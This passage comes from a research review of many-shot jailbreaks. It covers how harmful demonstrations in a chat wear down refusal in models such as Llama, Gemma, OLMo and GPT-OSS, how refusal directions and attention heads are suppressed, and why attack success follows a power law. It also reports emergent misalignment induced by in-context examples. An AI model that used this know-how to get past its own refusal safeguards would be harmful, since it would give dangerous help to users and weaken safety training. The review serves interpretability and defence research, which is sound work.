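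The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Gemma-4-31B and GPT-OSS-20B on 1,404 harmful queries from three public benchmarks, running each query with two random draws of demonstrations. The demonstrations appeared as earlier turns of the chat, with the harmless ones first except in experiments on order. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers in both the harmful and the harmless demonstrations, so a difference in authorship can't explain the results. Another model, WildGuard, classified each final response as a refusal or not. Every response that wasn't a refusal counted as compliance, including answers that might have been of little use.

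In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful. This counts against the total-count hypothesis, under which compliance depends only on the total number of demonstrations. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis for all three models at every total from 4 to 128.

The harmful demonstrations might also have differed from ordinary chat in topic or wording, so Dai and Patel repeated the test with harmless requests on safety-related subjects, and with the harmful requests rewritten to have a harmless aim but the same sentence structure. The three models showed the same trend with both sets of requests. They evidently respond to whether the assistant is complying with a harmful request. Attention heads that detected only the alternation between user and assistant couldn't produce this result, because the alternation is the same in every condition.

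The evidence is weaker for GPT-OSS-20B. With the rewritten requests, the test didn't reject the total-count hypothesis at any total. The model barely reacts to demonstrations, so its results can't show much about what it would learn from them.

Dai and Patel then fixed the number of harmful demonstrations $N_h$ at 8, 16 or 32, varied the number of harmless ones $N_b$, and fitted an equation for the probability of compliance $P$:

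$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\log(N_h+1) + \beta_2\log(N_b+1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of harmless demonstrations on harmful compliance. A positive value means that they make it more likely. The coefficient should be about zero under the harmful-count hypothesis.

| Model | Compliance without demonstrations | $\beta_2$ | Change in odds from 32 harmless demonstrations |
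|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.18 | × 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.20 | × 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.01 (not significant) | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.03 | × 1.12 |

The last column follows from the equation, since going from 0 to 32 harmless demonstrations multiplies the odds of compliance by $33^{\beta_2}$. If Gemma complied with half of the requests with no harmless demonstrations, it would comply with about a third with 32.

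OLMo therefore fits the harmful-count hypothesis, while Llama and Gemma fit the joint-count hypothesis with a substantial negative effect. The small positive effect in GPT-OSS-20B is statistically significant (p = 0.011), but even a trivial effect can reach significance in a sample of about 42,000 responses. Dai and Patel suggest that the model's developers may have trained it to resist harmful demonstrations but not mixtures of harmful and harmless ones.

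They suggest that the effect is negative in Llama and Gemma because ordinary helpful exchanges reinforce the persona of a helpful and harmless assistant. The effect could also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve a persona. In the toy model that Anil and colleagues proposed, an attention head averages over all the demonstrations, so each harmless one would reduce the weight of the harmful ones.

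One result for Llama is hard to explain by averaging alone. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, it complied 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations. If the harmless demonstrations were neutral and only diluted the average, the harmful ones should still have raised compliance at least slightly. The harmless ones seem to have pushed Llama towards refusal, as the character reading predicts, although this doesn't show that the model represents anything as rich as a character.

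### The effect of training

OLMo's developers have released versions of the model from several stages of training, so Dai and Patel could check when the harmless demonstrations stopped having an effect. The earliest version they tested, which had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, had partly learned to comply with anything. Its coefficient for harmless demonstrations was +0.09, so 32 of them would increase the odds of harmful compliance by about 38%.

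The next stage was direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The coefficient then fell to −0.01 and was no longer significant. A final stage of reinforcement learning lowered compliance overall but did not change the coefficient.

The same demonstrations can teach different things to two versions of the same model. Supervised fine-tuning apparently left refusal tied to a general willingness to cooperate, and preference optimization separated the two, at least in the model's behaviour. Dai and Patel did not establish whether its internal representations changed in the same way. They also had intermediate versions of only one model, so Llama and Gemma may have developed their negative coefficients differently.

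### Order matters

Dai and Patel also held the mix at 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations and changed only their order. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, lower when the two kinds alternated or appeared in random order, and lowest when the harmful ones came first or in the middle. Putting the harmful demonstrations last rather than first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. In GPT-OSS-20B, order changed compliance by only one or two points.

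This is hard to reconcile with theories that treat the demonstrations as evidence to be added up. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) propose such a theory for models that accept images and text in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*. They assume that a model has a safe mode and a harmful mode. Safety training makes the harmful mode unlikely initially, each harmful example adds to its log-odds, and each safe example subtracts from them. If every example of a kind counts equally, a prompt with 32 harmful and 32 safe examples should have the same effect in any order.

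The data could fit an account in which the demonstrations form a vector and later examples count for more. Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads mostly give more weight to the latest examples when all of them show the task equally clearly, and the same weighting would produce this recency effect. But a model that used each demonstration separately, without forming a vector, could also give later ones more weight.

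The theory's other predictions held up better. Zhang and colleagues found that, in prompts with eight examples, the success rate of text attacks rose with the share of harmful examples in all seven models they tested. In GPT-5.4, it rose from 12% when a quarter of the examples were harmful to 36% when all were. This extends the trend to a much more capable model than those Dai and Patel used, but it is weaker evidence about what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues list refusals as one kind of safe example, and replacing refusals with compliance would be expected to make a model more compliant.

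### Copying a format without complying

Dai and Patel compared format copying with compliance by starting every answer in the demonstrations with the same words, either a neutral label or a sentence agreeing to help, depending on the condition. They counted how often the model's own response began the same way, and measured compliance in separate runs without the added words.

Llama copied the neutral label in 86–92% of its responses, whatever share of the demonstrations was harmful. Its compliance ranged from 10.5 points below the level without demonstrations to 17 points above it. Gemma copied the neutral label in fewer than 3% of responses, but its compliance rose by 34–42 points. Since the model that copied far less had the larger rise in compliance, a single tendency to imitate the demonstrations is unlikely to explain both behaviours.

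When Llama refused, it still began with the neutral label 87% of the time and with the agreeing sentence 52% of the time. Gemma almost never used either when it refused, but it used the agreeing sentence in 52% of its compliant responses. In Gemma, refusal seems to override everything learned from the demonstrations, including the format, whereas whether Llama follows the format is largely separate from whether it refuses.

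In about half of its refusals, Llama opened by agreeing to help and then declined, so copying the first words of a compliant answer, as literal induction would, isn't sufficient for a jailbreak. Copying may still contribute, since including the agreeing sentence in the demonstrations made Llama and OLMo somewhat more compliant, though it lowered Gemma's compliance by 19–23 points.

Anil and colleagues had varied the format by swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, or replacing them with question and answer labels. The demonstrations taught Claude 2.0 to insult users. As the number of demonstrations grows, the negative log-probability of the harmful answer falls along a power law. Changing the labels shifted the power law's intercept (the starting level) considerably but left its exponent (the speed of the decline) much the same.

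The labels affected how likely an insult was initially, possibly because safety training hadn't covered the unfamiliar layouts, but had little effect on how quickly further demonstrations made it more likely. This suggests the model wasn't mainly learning to reproduce a familiar chat format, because it should then have learned more slowly in an unfamiliar one. It could still be building a different compliance vector for each layout at about the same speed.

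### From one harmful topic to another

A model that has learned to comply with harmful requests should also comply on topics missing from the demonstrations. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with final requests about deception. Demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations of deception, but demonstrations drawn only from the discrimination category failed. Most of the other categories they tested showed a similar pattern.

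In the discrimination prompts, the assistant complied every time and in the usual format, so the prompts should have worked if the model had learned a general rule of compliance or copied the format. But the examples fit a narrow rule (comply with requests of this type) as well as the general one, and Claude 2.0 apparently learned the narrow rule. A varied set of examples is hard to fit with any narrow rule. The task a model learns therefore depends on the range of examples, and a vector from a prompt on one topic might not be the one that makes a jailbreak work on another topic.

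Later evidence on variety is mixed. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the examples covered more harm categories. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, found no consistent advantage for varied demonstrations over single-topic ones. They suggest that the source of the examples might matter, since they used public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model write new examples.

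### When harmless demonstrations work better

Kim and colleagues also report a result that contradicts Dai and Patel more directly. They filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless ones, or an equal mixture. In Llama models, harmless demonstrations were at least as effective as harmful ones, and often more so. One of these models was Llama-3.1-8B, in which Dai and Patel found that harmless demonstrations reduced compliance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models acquire a general tendency to respond, whatever the content, which is the "comply with anything" reading.

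Unlike Dai and Patel, Kim and colleagues preceded the demonstrations with an instruction that encouraged the model to misbehave, and this difference probably matters. With a safe instruction instead, the models had mostly resisted the attack. Since the instruction in the main experiments already encouraged harmful behaviour, the examples may only have had to avoid making the model more likely to refuse. Overtly harmful examples might do that less well than harmless ones. Kim and colleagues also used far longer prompts than Dai and Patel, so an effect of length could have hidden the effect of content. Their test used only 50 final requests, though with five random orderings of the examples.

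Before instruction tuning, harmful demonstrations worked better than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-8B, as one would expect. The tuned version was more resistant to harmful demonstrations but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Kim and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers reported using supervised fine-tuning to improve its defences against many-shot jailbreaks. If that training taught the model to recognise long runs of harmful exchanges, it would miss harmless ones. The result wouldn't then show that a model without such training learns the same thing from both kinds of demonstration.

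Even so, the conflicting results limit what can be concluded about Llama. Harmless demonstrations counteract harmful ones in moderately long chats without a special instruction, but apparently not in very long prompts with a hostile instruction.

### Behaviour to continue or text to read

If the character reading is right, and demonstrations of bad conduct lead a model to play a bad character, the model should also behave badly when a user asks something innocent. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a narrow set of bad examples changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. They first observed it after fine-tuning, but examples in a prompt can also cause it.

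Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much of this effect comes from the harmful text itself. They presented the same sets of eight answers, which contained reckless advice on money or extreme sports, either as an assistant's replies to users or as excerpts from documents. They then put 64 questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, many of them on unrelated topics such as philosophy or the model's wishes.

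When the financial advice appeared as demonstrations, 30.6% of Gemini's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.6% when it appeared as documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was nearly as large after Liu and colleagues removed every question related to money, physical risk, health or illegality. Human raters who didn't know which condition an answer came from found a similar difference.

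Further variations on the financial advice showed what mattered about the presentation:

| Presentation of the same harmful answers | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, labelled as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
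| Documents, with an instruction to continue in that style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer format had almost no effect by itself. The instruction to continue wasn't enough either, because it produced no misaligned answers when paired with sensible advice of the same length. Misaligned answers required both harmful content and a reason for Gemini to treat that content as its own behaviour. A description of a misaligned persona could replace the demonstrations, which further supports the character reading.

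A many-shot jailbreak supplies both ingredients, since it presents harmful answers as the assistant's own earlier turns and leaves the next turn open. If the same mechanism is at work, neither the harmful text alone nor its length should be enough to jailbreak a model. But the comparison is loose, because Liu and colleagues measured bad answers to innocent questions, whereas a jailbreak has to overcome the model's refusal to answer a harmful one. Many-shot jailbreaks also get stronger with more demonstrations, but with one set of financial examples, misalignment fell from about 40% with two to eight demonstrations to 8% with 64. Liu and colleagues caution that the choice of examples or the length of the prompt could have caused the fall.

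Not all models behave like Gemini. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap between demonstrations and documents. When instructed to continue, it followed harmful answers in its own earlier turns but largely ignored the same text from a software tool. Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak effect. In a small initial test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition, and a range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap.

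Liu and colleagues also looked for a corresponding direction inside GPT-OSS-20B. They found one associated with harmful content framed as behaviour to continue, and the direction derived from financial advice carried over to sports. But subtracting it from the model's activations reduced misalignment no more reliably than subtracting random directions, and adding it failed to induce misalignment. They therefore describe the direction as a correlate and make no causal claim about it. To count as a compliance representation, a direction would have to affect the model's behaviour in these interventions.

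### Which reading fits which model

Of the four readings, format copying fits the evidence least well. Llama copies the format while refusing, and Gemma complies without copying it. In Claude 2.0, the speed of learning hardly depends on the labels.

The idea that models learn to "comply with anything" partly fits the early version of OLMo, because harmless demonstrations made it more compliant, though less so than harmful ones. It might also fit Llama under the conditions Kim and colleagues used. It doesn't fit the finished versions of OLMo or Gemma, or Llama in an ordinary chat.

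"Comply with harmful requests" best describes the task that the finished OLMo learns, since only the harmful demonstrations make a difference. It also fits Claude 2.0, provided that the demonstrations are varied enough to rule out a narrower task. It is incomplete for Gemma and Llama, because harmless demonstrations counteract the harmful ones. A choice between a careful character and a careless one would explain this better, and would also explain the spread of bad behaviour in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1. The demonstrations have too little effect on GPT-OSS-20B for the jailbreak experiments to favour any explanation.

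These differences affect how researchers should look for the compliance representation. In Gemma, subtracting the average activations on harmless demonstrations from those on harmful ones would mix the harmful demonstrations' push towards compliance with the harmless ones' push towards refusal. Using a prompt without demonstrations as a second baseline would help separate the two effects.

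## What changes inside the model, and does it outweigh refusal?

In most models Dai and Patel tested, harmful demonstrations raise compliance because of their content. This result doesn't show whether the model overrides refusal or never begins it. To find out, researchers have to measure refusal inside the model as the demonstrations accumulate.

### One refusal direction or several

The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024 gave other researchers a simple way to do this. Let $x$ be the residual stream at some token and $r$ the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product $x \cdot r$ is then the amount of refusal signal in $x$. A researcher can remove this signal, or add more of it with some strength $\alpha$:

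$$x' = x - (x \cdot r)\,r \qquad \text{or} \qquad x' = x + \alpha r$$

Later work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025, summarised in *Minionese*, 2026) showed that whole families of directions can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared refusal directions for categories ranging from hate speech to questions with missing information, and found that they typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4–0.6. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless.

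Removing a direction had less uniform effects. In Llama 3 8B, removing the direction for a single category stopped 14–39% of refusals, depending on the category, while removing one derived from all 11 categories stopped about 70%. In Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 0–14% and 81%. The categories seem to share core refusal features, and each single-category direction seems to capture only some of them.

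A many-shot prompt could therefore weaken one refusal direction while other parts of the mechanism keep working. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a model specially trained to refuse through several directions, prompt-based jailbreaks weakened five of the directions unevenly, by between 10% and 58%.

### Three ways for refusal to fail

Normally, a model recognises that a request is harmful, and this recognition triggers refusal. A jailbreak could interfere in three places:

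- The model doesn't recognise the harm, so nothing triggers refusal.
- The model recognises the harm, but this fails to trigger refusal.
- The harm triggers refusal as usual, but something else in the model pushes harder towards answering.

Refusal is outweighed only in the last case. A compliance representation might cause either of the others, for example by making harmful requests look ordinary. The in-context-learning account would then be right that the demonstrations build a compliance representation, but wrong about how they defeat refusal.

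*HARC* measures harm recognition and refusal separately in three other kinds of jailbreak, and finds a different pattern in each. When the attacker gave Llama-3.1-8B a persona to play, harm recognition persisted, but the refusal signal was weak. When the attacker disguised the request as code, both signals were weak. When the attacker kept rewording the request until it worked, harm recognition failed, but the refusal signal was present and the model complied anyway. The study didn't include many-shot jailbreaks.

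It also found that recognition of harm returned once the model was writing its answer, even in attacks that had suppressed that recognition beforehand. A strong harm signal in the middle of a harmful answer therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the request as harmful before it started answering, so measurements have to come from before that point.

Even a measurement at the right place can mislead, because the residual stream is a sum. Suppose the heads responsible for refusal normally add 3 units along the refusal direction, and during a jailbreak the total falls to 1. The refusal heads may still add 3 while compliance heads subtract 2, or the demonstrations may weaken the refusal heads' response so that they add only 1, with no contribution from compliance heads. Telling these cases apart requires looking at individual heads.

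Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, measured how much each attention head in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B contributed to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. They used successful attacks of several types, including many-shot jailbreaks. In each model, about 20 heads supported refusal of a plain harmful request but did so much less under attack. Another 17 to 19 heads, mostly in the middle layers, supported refusal more strongly under attack.

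Yin and colleagues then subtracted the refusal signal from the output of eight of the weakened heads while the models processed plain harmful requests. Llama 3's compliance rate rose from almost zero to 95%, and Llama 2's rose to 82%. The same intervention on about 20 random heads produced compliance rates of 4% and 10%. This suggests that jailbreaks can succeed by suppressing a few heads that would normally trigger refusal. However, the intervention removes the refusal signal directly, so the result partly follows from the design.

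More than 60% of the weakened heads were in the first four layers. This is hard to explain by in-context learning, because a layer's output can affect only later layers. Todd and colleagues added their function vectors about a third of the way through the network. If a compliance vector also forms around there, it forms too late to weaken heads in the first four layers. It could still outweigh whatever refusal signal remains, or the many-shot prompts might follow a different pattern from the other attacks. Yin and colleagues pooled all the attacks, so their results can't show whether either possibility is true.

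Some evidence suggests that different jailbreaks work in similar ways. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) calculated a "jailbreak vector" for each effective type in a collection of 26. This vector is the average change in the residual stream at the end of a harmful request when the jailbreak is added. They then reran successful jailbreaks while subtracting these vectors, including vectors from other types. In the four models they studied most closely, fewer than 5% of the attacks still worked on average, compared with 57–71% when they subtracted a random vector.

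The vectors share a weaker harm signal. When Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors before subtracting them, 30–48% of attacks survived in three of the four models. Only 7% survived in the fourth, MPT 7B, so the vectors must also share something else. One effective attack type, labelled "few-shot", fitted the general pattern, but Ball and colleagues caution that many-shot jailbreaks "may operate through distinctly different processes".

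### The drift towards harmless requests

The most direct evidence on many-shot jailbreaks comes from Chen and colleagues, who tracked how a model's internal state for one harmful request changes as demonstrations accumulate. They ran Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on harmful and harmless requests without any context, and used principal component analysis to find the two dimensions along which the states varied most. Plotted on these dimensions, harmful and harmless requests occupy separate regions. The researchers then placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and plotted the state at the request's final token.

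With one demonstration, the state was in the harmful region, and the models refused. The state moved steadily toward the harmless region as the number of demonstrations rose, and was entirely inside it with 16 in both models.

The harmful request's state came to resemble that of a harmless request, which would happen if the model no longer recognised the harm or no longer started to refuse. The map can't separate these two possibilities, because harmful requests normally differ from harmless ones in both respects. It also can't rule out that a separate compliance vector outweighed an intact refusal. Such a vector could have left the request in the harmful region, but if it pointed towards the harmless region, it would move the state in the way observed while the refusal heads worked normally.

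A more basic problem is that Chen and colleagues report no control with neutral text of the same length before the harmful request, which would show how much of the drift comes from the harmful content. They drew the map using only requests that stood alone, and any text placed before a request might shift its state. Passive dilution also predicts a drift towards the harmless side, because the harm signal should fade as the prompt grows, so the drift doesn't favour either explanation.

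The drift also doesn't closely match the models' behaviour. With 16 demonstrations, the plotted state had moved completely to the harmless side, yet even with 32, the attack succeeded on only 63.5% of requests from a standard benchmark in Llama. In Qwen, it succeeded on 39.5% in the paper's main results and 22% in a later experiment. Other requests may have drifted less than the one on the map. If they didn't, a state that looks harmless on the map can still lead to refusal, so the map must be missing something important.

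### Does the context act like fine-tuning?

Chen and colleagues base their comparison with temporary fine-tuning on a derivation in two parts.

In the first part, they rewrite the effect of the context as a temporary change in the weights. Attention produces an output $A$, which a later component multiplies by a weight matrix $W$. With context $C$ and request $x$, the result is $W A(C,x)$. The model would get the same result without the context if its weights were slightly different:

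$$W A(C,x) = (W + \Delta W)\,A(x), \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^\top}{\lVert A(x) \rVert^2}$$

In an example with single numbers, if the weight is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 5, the result rises from 6 to 15. Without the context, the attention output stays at 2, but changing the weight to 7.5 also gives 15. Chen and colleagues apply this idea to one token of context at a time, so a long prompt becomes a sequence of small weight updates.

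The equation holds exactly for any context, including harmless ones, so it isn't evidence that harmful demonstrations have a special effect. It is also compatible with function vectors, since $A(C,x) - A(x)$ is whatever attention adds because of the context, and heads that carry a compliance vector would contribute to it.

In the second part, they treat the context as one small step of training on the harmful answers. The training loss on demonstration $i$ falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. Let $g_i$ be its gradient, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's internal state for the request, $Z$, responds to small changes in the weights. For $N$ demonstrations and a step of size $\eta$, the state changes by approximately

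$$\Delta Z \approx -\eta\, J\, \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

Each demonstration contributes a shift, and the shifts add up. This first-order approximation ignores how the demonstrations interact and is reliable only if the step is small. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out architectural details and differences in safety training.

The link between the two parts is weak. The weight update in the first equation contains no training loss, so it doesn't necessarily make harmful answers more likely. Chen and colleagues assume that it does when they write the second equation. They then conclude that a many-shot prompt puts the model in a state equivalent to fine-tuning, which is a much stronger claim than the derivation supports.

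The formula also does not explain why the drift grows. It divides the sum by $N$, so it gives the average shift per demonstration. If 16 similar demonstrations each contribute about the same shift, the average is no larger than the shift from one. For the drift to grow, the step size $\eta$ would have to increase with the number of demonstrations, and the derivation gives no reason why it should.

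A better test would be to fine-tune a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and check whether its internal state moves in the same direction. Chen and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their analogy may still be useful, and they base a defence on it, but it doesn't show which attention heads are responsible or what happens to refusal.

### Further from refusal-steered states

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, found that harmful demonstrations did not put Llama-3.2-1B in a state similar to the one created by removing its refusal direction. The two states might be similar if demonstrations worked by cancelling the refusal signal. The researchers removed the refusal direction while the model processed ten harmful requests without demonstrations, and recorded the resulting "steered" states. Then, without modifying the model, they put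 up to 64 harmful demonstrations before the same requests and measured the straight-line distance from the model's states to the steered states.

The distance was smallest with no demonstrations and grew as Mishra and colleagues added more, even though the attack began to work at 32 to 64. They conclude that many-shot prompting and steering get past refusal by different means.

Straight-line distance is a blunt measure, however, because it counts every difference between two states, whether or not the difference has anything to do with refusal. Imagine a state with only two components, the refusal signal and everything else:

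| State | Refusal signal | Everything else | Distance from steered state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered, no demonstrations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsteered, no demonstrations | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Unsteered, many demonstrations | 1 | 8 | $\sqrt{1^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.1$ |

In this invented example, the demonstrations remove 80% of the refusal signal, nearly as much as steering does. The distance still grows because the long prompt also changes the rest of the state. A real state has thousands of other components, and dozens of earlier exchanges will affect many of them. Measuring only the refusal signal would be more informative.

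Mishra and colleagues also prove that, almost surely, no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered state. Possible prompts are countable, so the states they produce are separate points in a continuous space, and steering will practically always land between them. The proof doesn't rule out a prompt that produces a very similar state, and two slightly different states can have the same effect on the answer. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close a prompt can come to future work.

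Their results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, because a state can move towards the harmless region on a two-dimensional map while moving away from the steered state in all the other dimensions. The model is also small, and some of the successful attacks may be cases where it lost track of the request. In one printed example, a request for a program to break into a secure network, the model with 64 demonstrations stopped refusing but wrote about promoting a secure network instead.

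The proof does matter for testing the account. Adding a compliance vector by hand creates a state that no prompt produces, so even if the model then complies, a many-shot prompt may not rely on the same vector.

### Heads that follow false examples

The clearest example of demonstrations overriding a model's usual behavior comes from ordinary classification. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, with up to 40 examples in the prompt. In some prompts, all the examples had wrong labels. The researchers then worked out what answer each model would have given if it had stopped after each layer.

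In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer (around 13 of 28 in GPT-J), accuracy kept improving with correct examples but fell with wrong ones, ending lower than it had been halfway through the model.

Halawi and colleagues traced this mainly to attention heads in the later layers. When they disabled those heads in GPT-J, accuracy with wrong examples rose from 37% to 48%, about as much as when they disabled the later layers entirely. Some of the heads were "false induction heads", which attend to the wrong labels of similar earlier examples and make the model more likely to repeat them. Removing just five heads narrowed the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by 38.9% on average and had almost no effect on accuracy with correct examples.

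Outweighing refusal would work much like this, with refusal in place of the right answer. The model would partly work out its usual response, and later heads would then push it towards what the examples show. But a jailbroken model has to write a new answer to a new request, while a false induction head has a specific label to copy.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a more flexible version, using off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the examples is one too high. The model first does the normal addition, then applies an extra step inferred from the examples. A many-shot jailbreak might similarly leave the model's usual reaction to a harmful request in place and add a step that makes it answer anyway. The model would then still register the request as harmful. Neither study tested harmful requests, so this is a guess.

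Disabling a few attention heads can restore refusal under some other jailbreaks. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that disabling some heads makes a jailbreak more successful, while disabling others makes it less so. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that disabling carefully selected heads reduces compliance with jailbreaks and mostly leaves answers to harmless requests intact, whereas weakening those heads had small and inconsistent effects. Neither study identified these heads as carrying a function vector.

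### Holding two tasks at once

Compliance can outweigh refusal only if the model can represent both at once. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) showed in *Everything Everywhere All at Once* that models can do this with ordinary tasks. They mixed examples of several tasks in one prompt, such as writing the answer to a sum in digits, English, French or Spanish, and measured the probability of each task's answer coming next. On one such prompt, Llama 3 70B gave 52% to one form of the correct answer and between 11% and 22% to each of the other three.

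In Llama 3 8B, the task vector from a prompt that mixed examples of different tasks lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and its position depended on the proportions of the examples. When Xiong and colleagues inserted a weighted average of two task vectors, the model gave some probability to both tasks, but it gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt. Blending vectors therefore only partly explains how the model handles mixed prompts.

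A many-shot jailbreak could work like this, with each demonstration moving some probability from refusal to compliance. The model might then refuse a request on one attempt and give a harmful answer to the same request on the next. Xiong and colleagues note that a model usually settles on one task after its first token. Refusal may be more persistent, since in Dai and Patel's experiments Llama-3.1-8B sometimes agreed to help and then declined. Refusal also comes from training, whereas all the competing tasks in Xiong and colleagues' experiments came from the prompt.

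### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have extracted a function vector from harmful demonstrations, or disabled function-vector heads during a many-shot jailbreak. The studies of many-shot prompts describe how internal states change, while the studies that disable heads use other tasks or other attacks. Researchers could close this gap with an open model that usually refuses harmful requests but gives in to many-shot prompts, such as Gemma-4-31B:

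1. **Select the heads.** One set would come from the procedure that Todd and colleagues used, applied to harmless tasks such as antonyms. This set tests whether the jailbreak relies on the machinery of ordinary in-context learning. A second set would come from comparing prompts in which the assistant answers harmful requests with prompts in which it refuses the same requests. This would catch a compliance vector that other heads carry.
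2. **Disable them during a jailbreak.** The researchers would use requests and topics that played no part in selecting the heads. From the end of the final request onwards, they would replace each head's output with its average on neutral documents of the same length. Harmless conversations would be a worse choice, because they push Gemma towards refusal.
3. **Measure more than compliance.** They would record harmful answers, refusals and nonsense separately, along with the harm signal and the output of each refusal head just before the answer begins.

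The experiment would need several controls. Disabling random heads from the same layers would show whether disabling the same number of any heads restores refusal. Disabling induction heads that don't carry function vectors would test whether the model is merely copying. Researchers would also have to disable heads that promote compliance separately from heads that oppose it, as with Wang's writers and cancellers. Repeating the procedure with harmless requests would show whether the model has started refusing everything.

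The competing explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Refusal heads during the jailbreak | After disabling function-vector heads | With neutral text instead of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A compliance vector outweighs refusal | Active | The model refuses | The model refuses |
| A compliance vector stops refusal from starting | Weak | Refusal heads recover and the model refuses | The model refuses |
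| The model uses each demonstration separately | Active or weak | Little change | The model refuses |
| The model copies the start of earlier answers | Active or weak | Little change, but disabling induction heads restores refusal | The model refuses |
| Passive dilution | Weak | Little change | The model complies about as often as with demonstrations |

A mixed result is quite likely, because several of these processes could operate together. If disabling the heads restored refusal in only a third of cases, for example, a compliance vector would be one cause among others. If disabling them didn't restore refusal at all, the result would be harder to interpret, because the task might depend on more heads than the researchers had selected.

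Researchers could start with the last column, since it requires no selection of heads. They could repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment with neutral text, and again with harmless demonstrations, to test whether the drift depends on harmful content. They could also run the same comparison in GPT-OSS-20B, which largely resists the attack, to see whether its internal state stays in the harmful region or drifts as it does in the other models while GPT-OSS-20B still refuses.

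## Why does attack success follow a power law, and why does safety training only delay it?

Without ablations of function-vector heads, the case for the in-context-learning account still rests largely on behavioural evidence. Some of the most detailed evidence is a curve relating the number of demonstrations to the probability of a harmful answer. Researchers have used its shape to argue about the mechanism and to predict how long safety training will remain effective.

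### The power law

Counting harmful responses is a crude way to follow the effect of demonstrations. A model may refuse every request in a sample while the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model gave to one particular harmful answer to each final request. They took the negative logarithm of that probability, which is 0 for a certain answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely, and averaged it over many requests. On every harmful task they tested, the average followed a power law in the number of demonstrations $n$:

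$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n)\big] = C\,n^{-a} + K$$

The constant $C$ is the intercept, the exponent $a$ sets how quickly the curve falls, and $K$ is a floor that remains however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If $K$ is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope $-a$ on a log-log plot.

With invented values of $C = 8$, $a = 0.5$ and $K = 0$, the law gives:

| Demonstrations | Negative log-probability | Probability of the answer |
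|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% |

Every fourfold increase in demonstrations halves the negative log-probability. This decline is steady, but the probability itself stays negligible at first, then becomes substantial. This may be why a few demonstrations had little effect on Claude 2.0.

The power law holds quite widely. On questions that test for psychopathic traits, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all followed it once they had enough demonstrations. In Claude 2.0, the exponents were similar for all four categories of misuse, although the requests had little in common. Six harmless tasks also followed power laws. Anil and colleagues ran these on Claude 2.0's base model, before any safety training, so the harmful and harmless curves are similar but come from two versions of the model.

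However, the measure covers the whole text of the answer. An answer with dozens of words has a very low probability even if the model is certain to comply, because the model could comply in many other words. Since the demonstrations and the final answers came from the same dataset, part of the decline could reflect the model learning their style and length. The personality questions avoid this problem because their answers are just yes or no. They show the same kind of curve, so learning a style can't be the whole explanation.

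### One head that averages

The toy model that Anil and colleagues proposed shows how a task vector could produce a power law. Suppose that demonstration $i$ would contribute the vector $v_i$ if the attention head attended to nothing else. With $n$ demonstrations and equal attention to each, the head's output is their average:

$$h_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i$$

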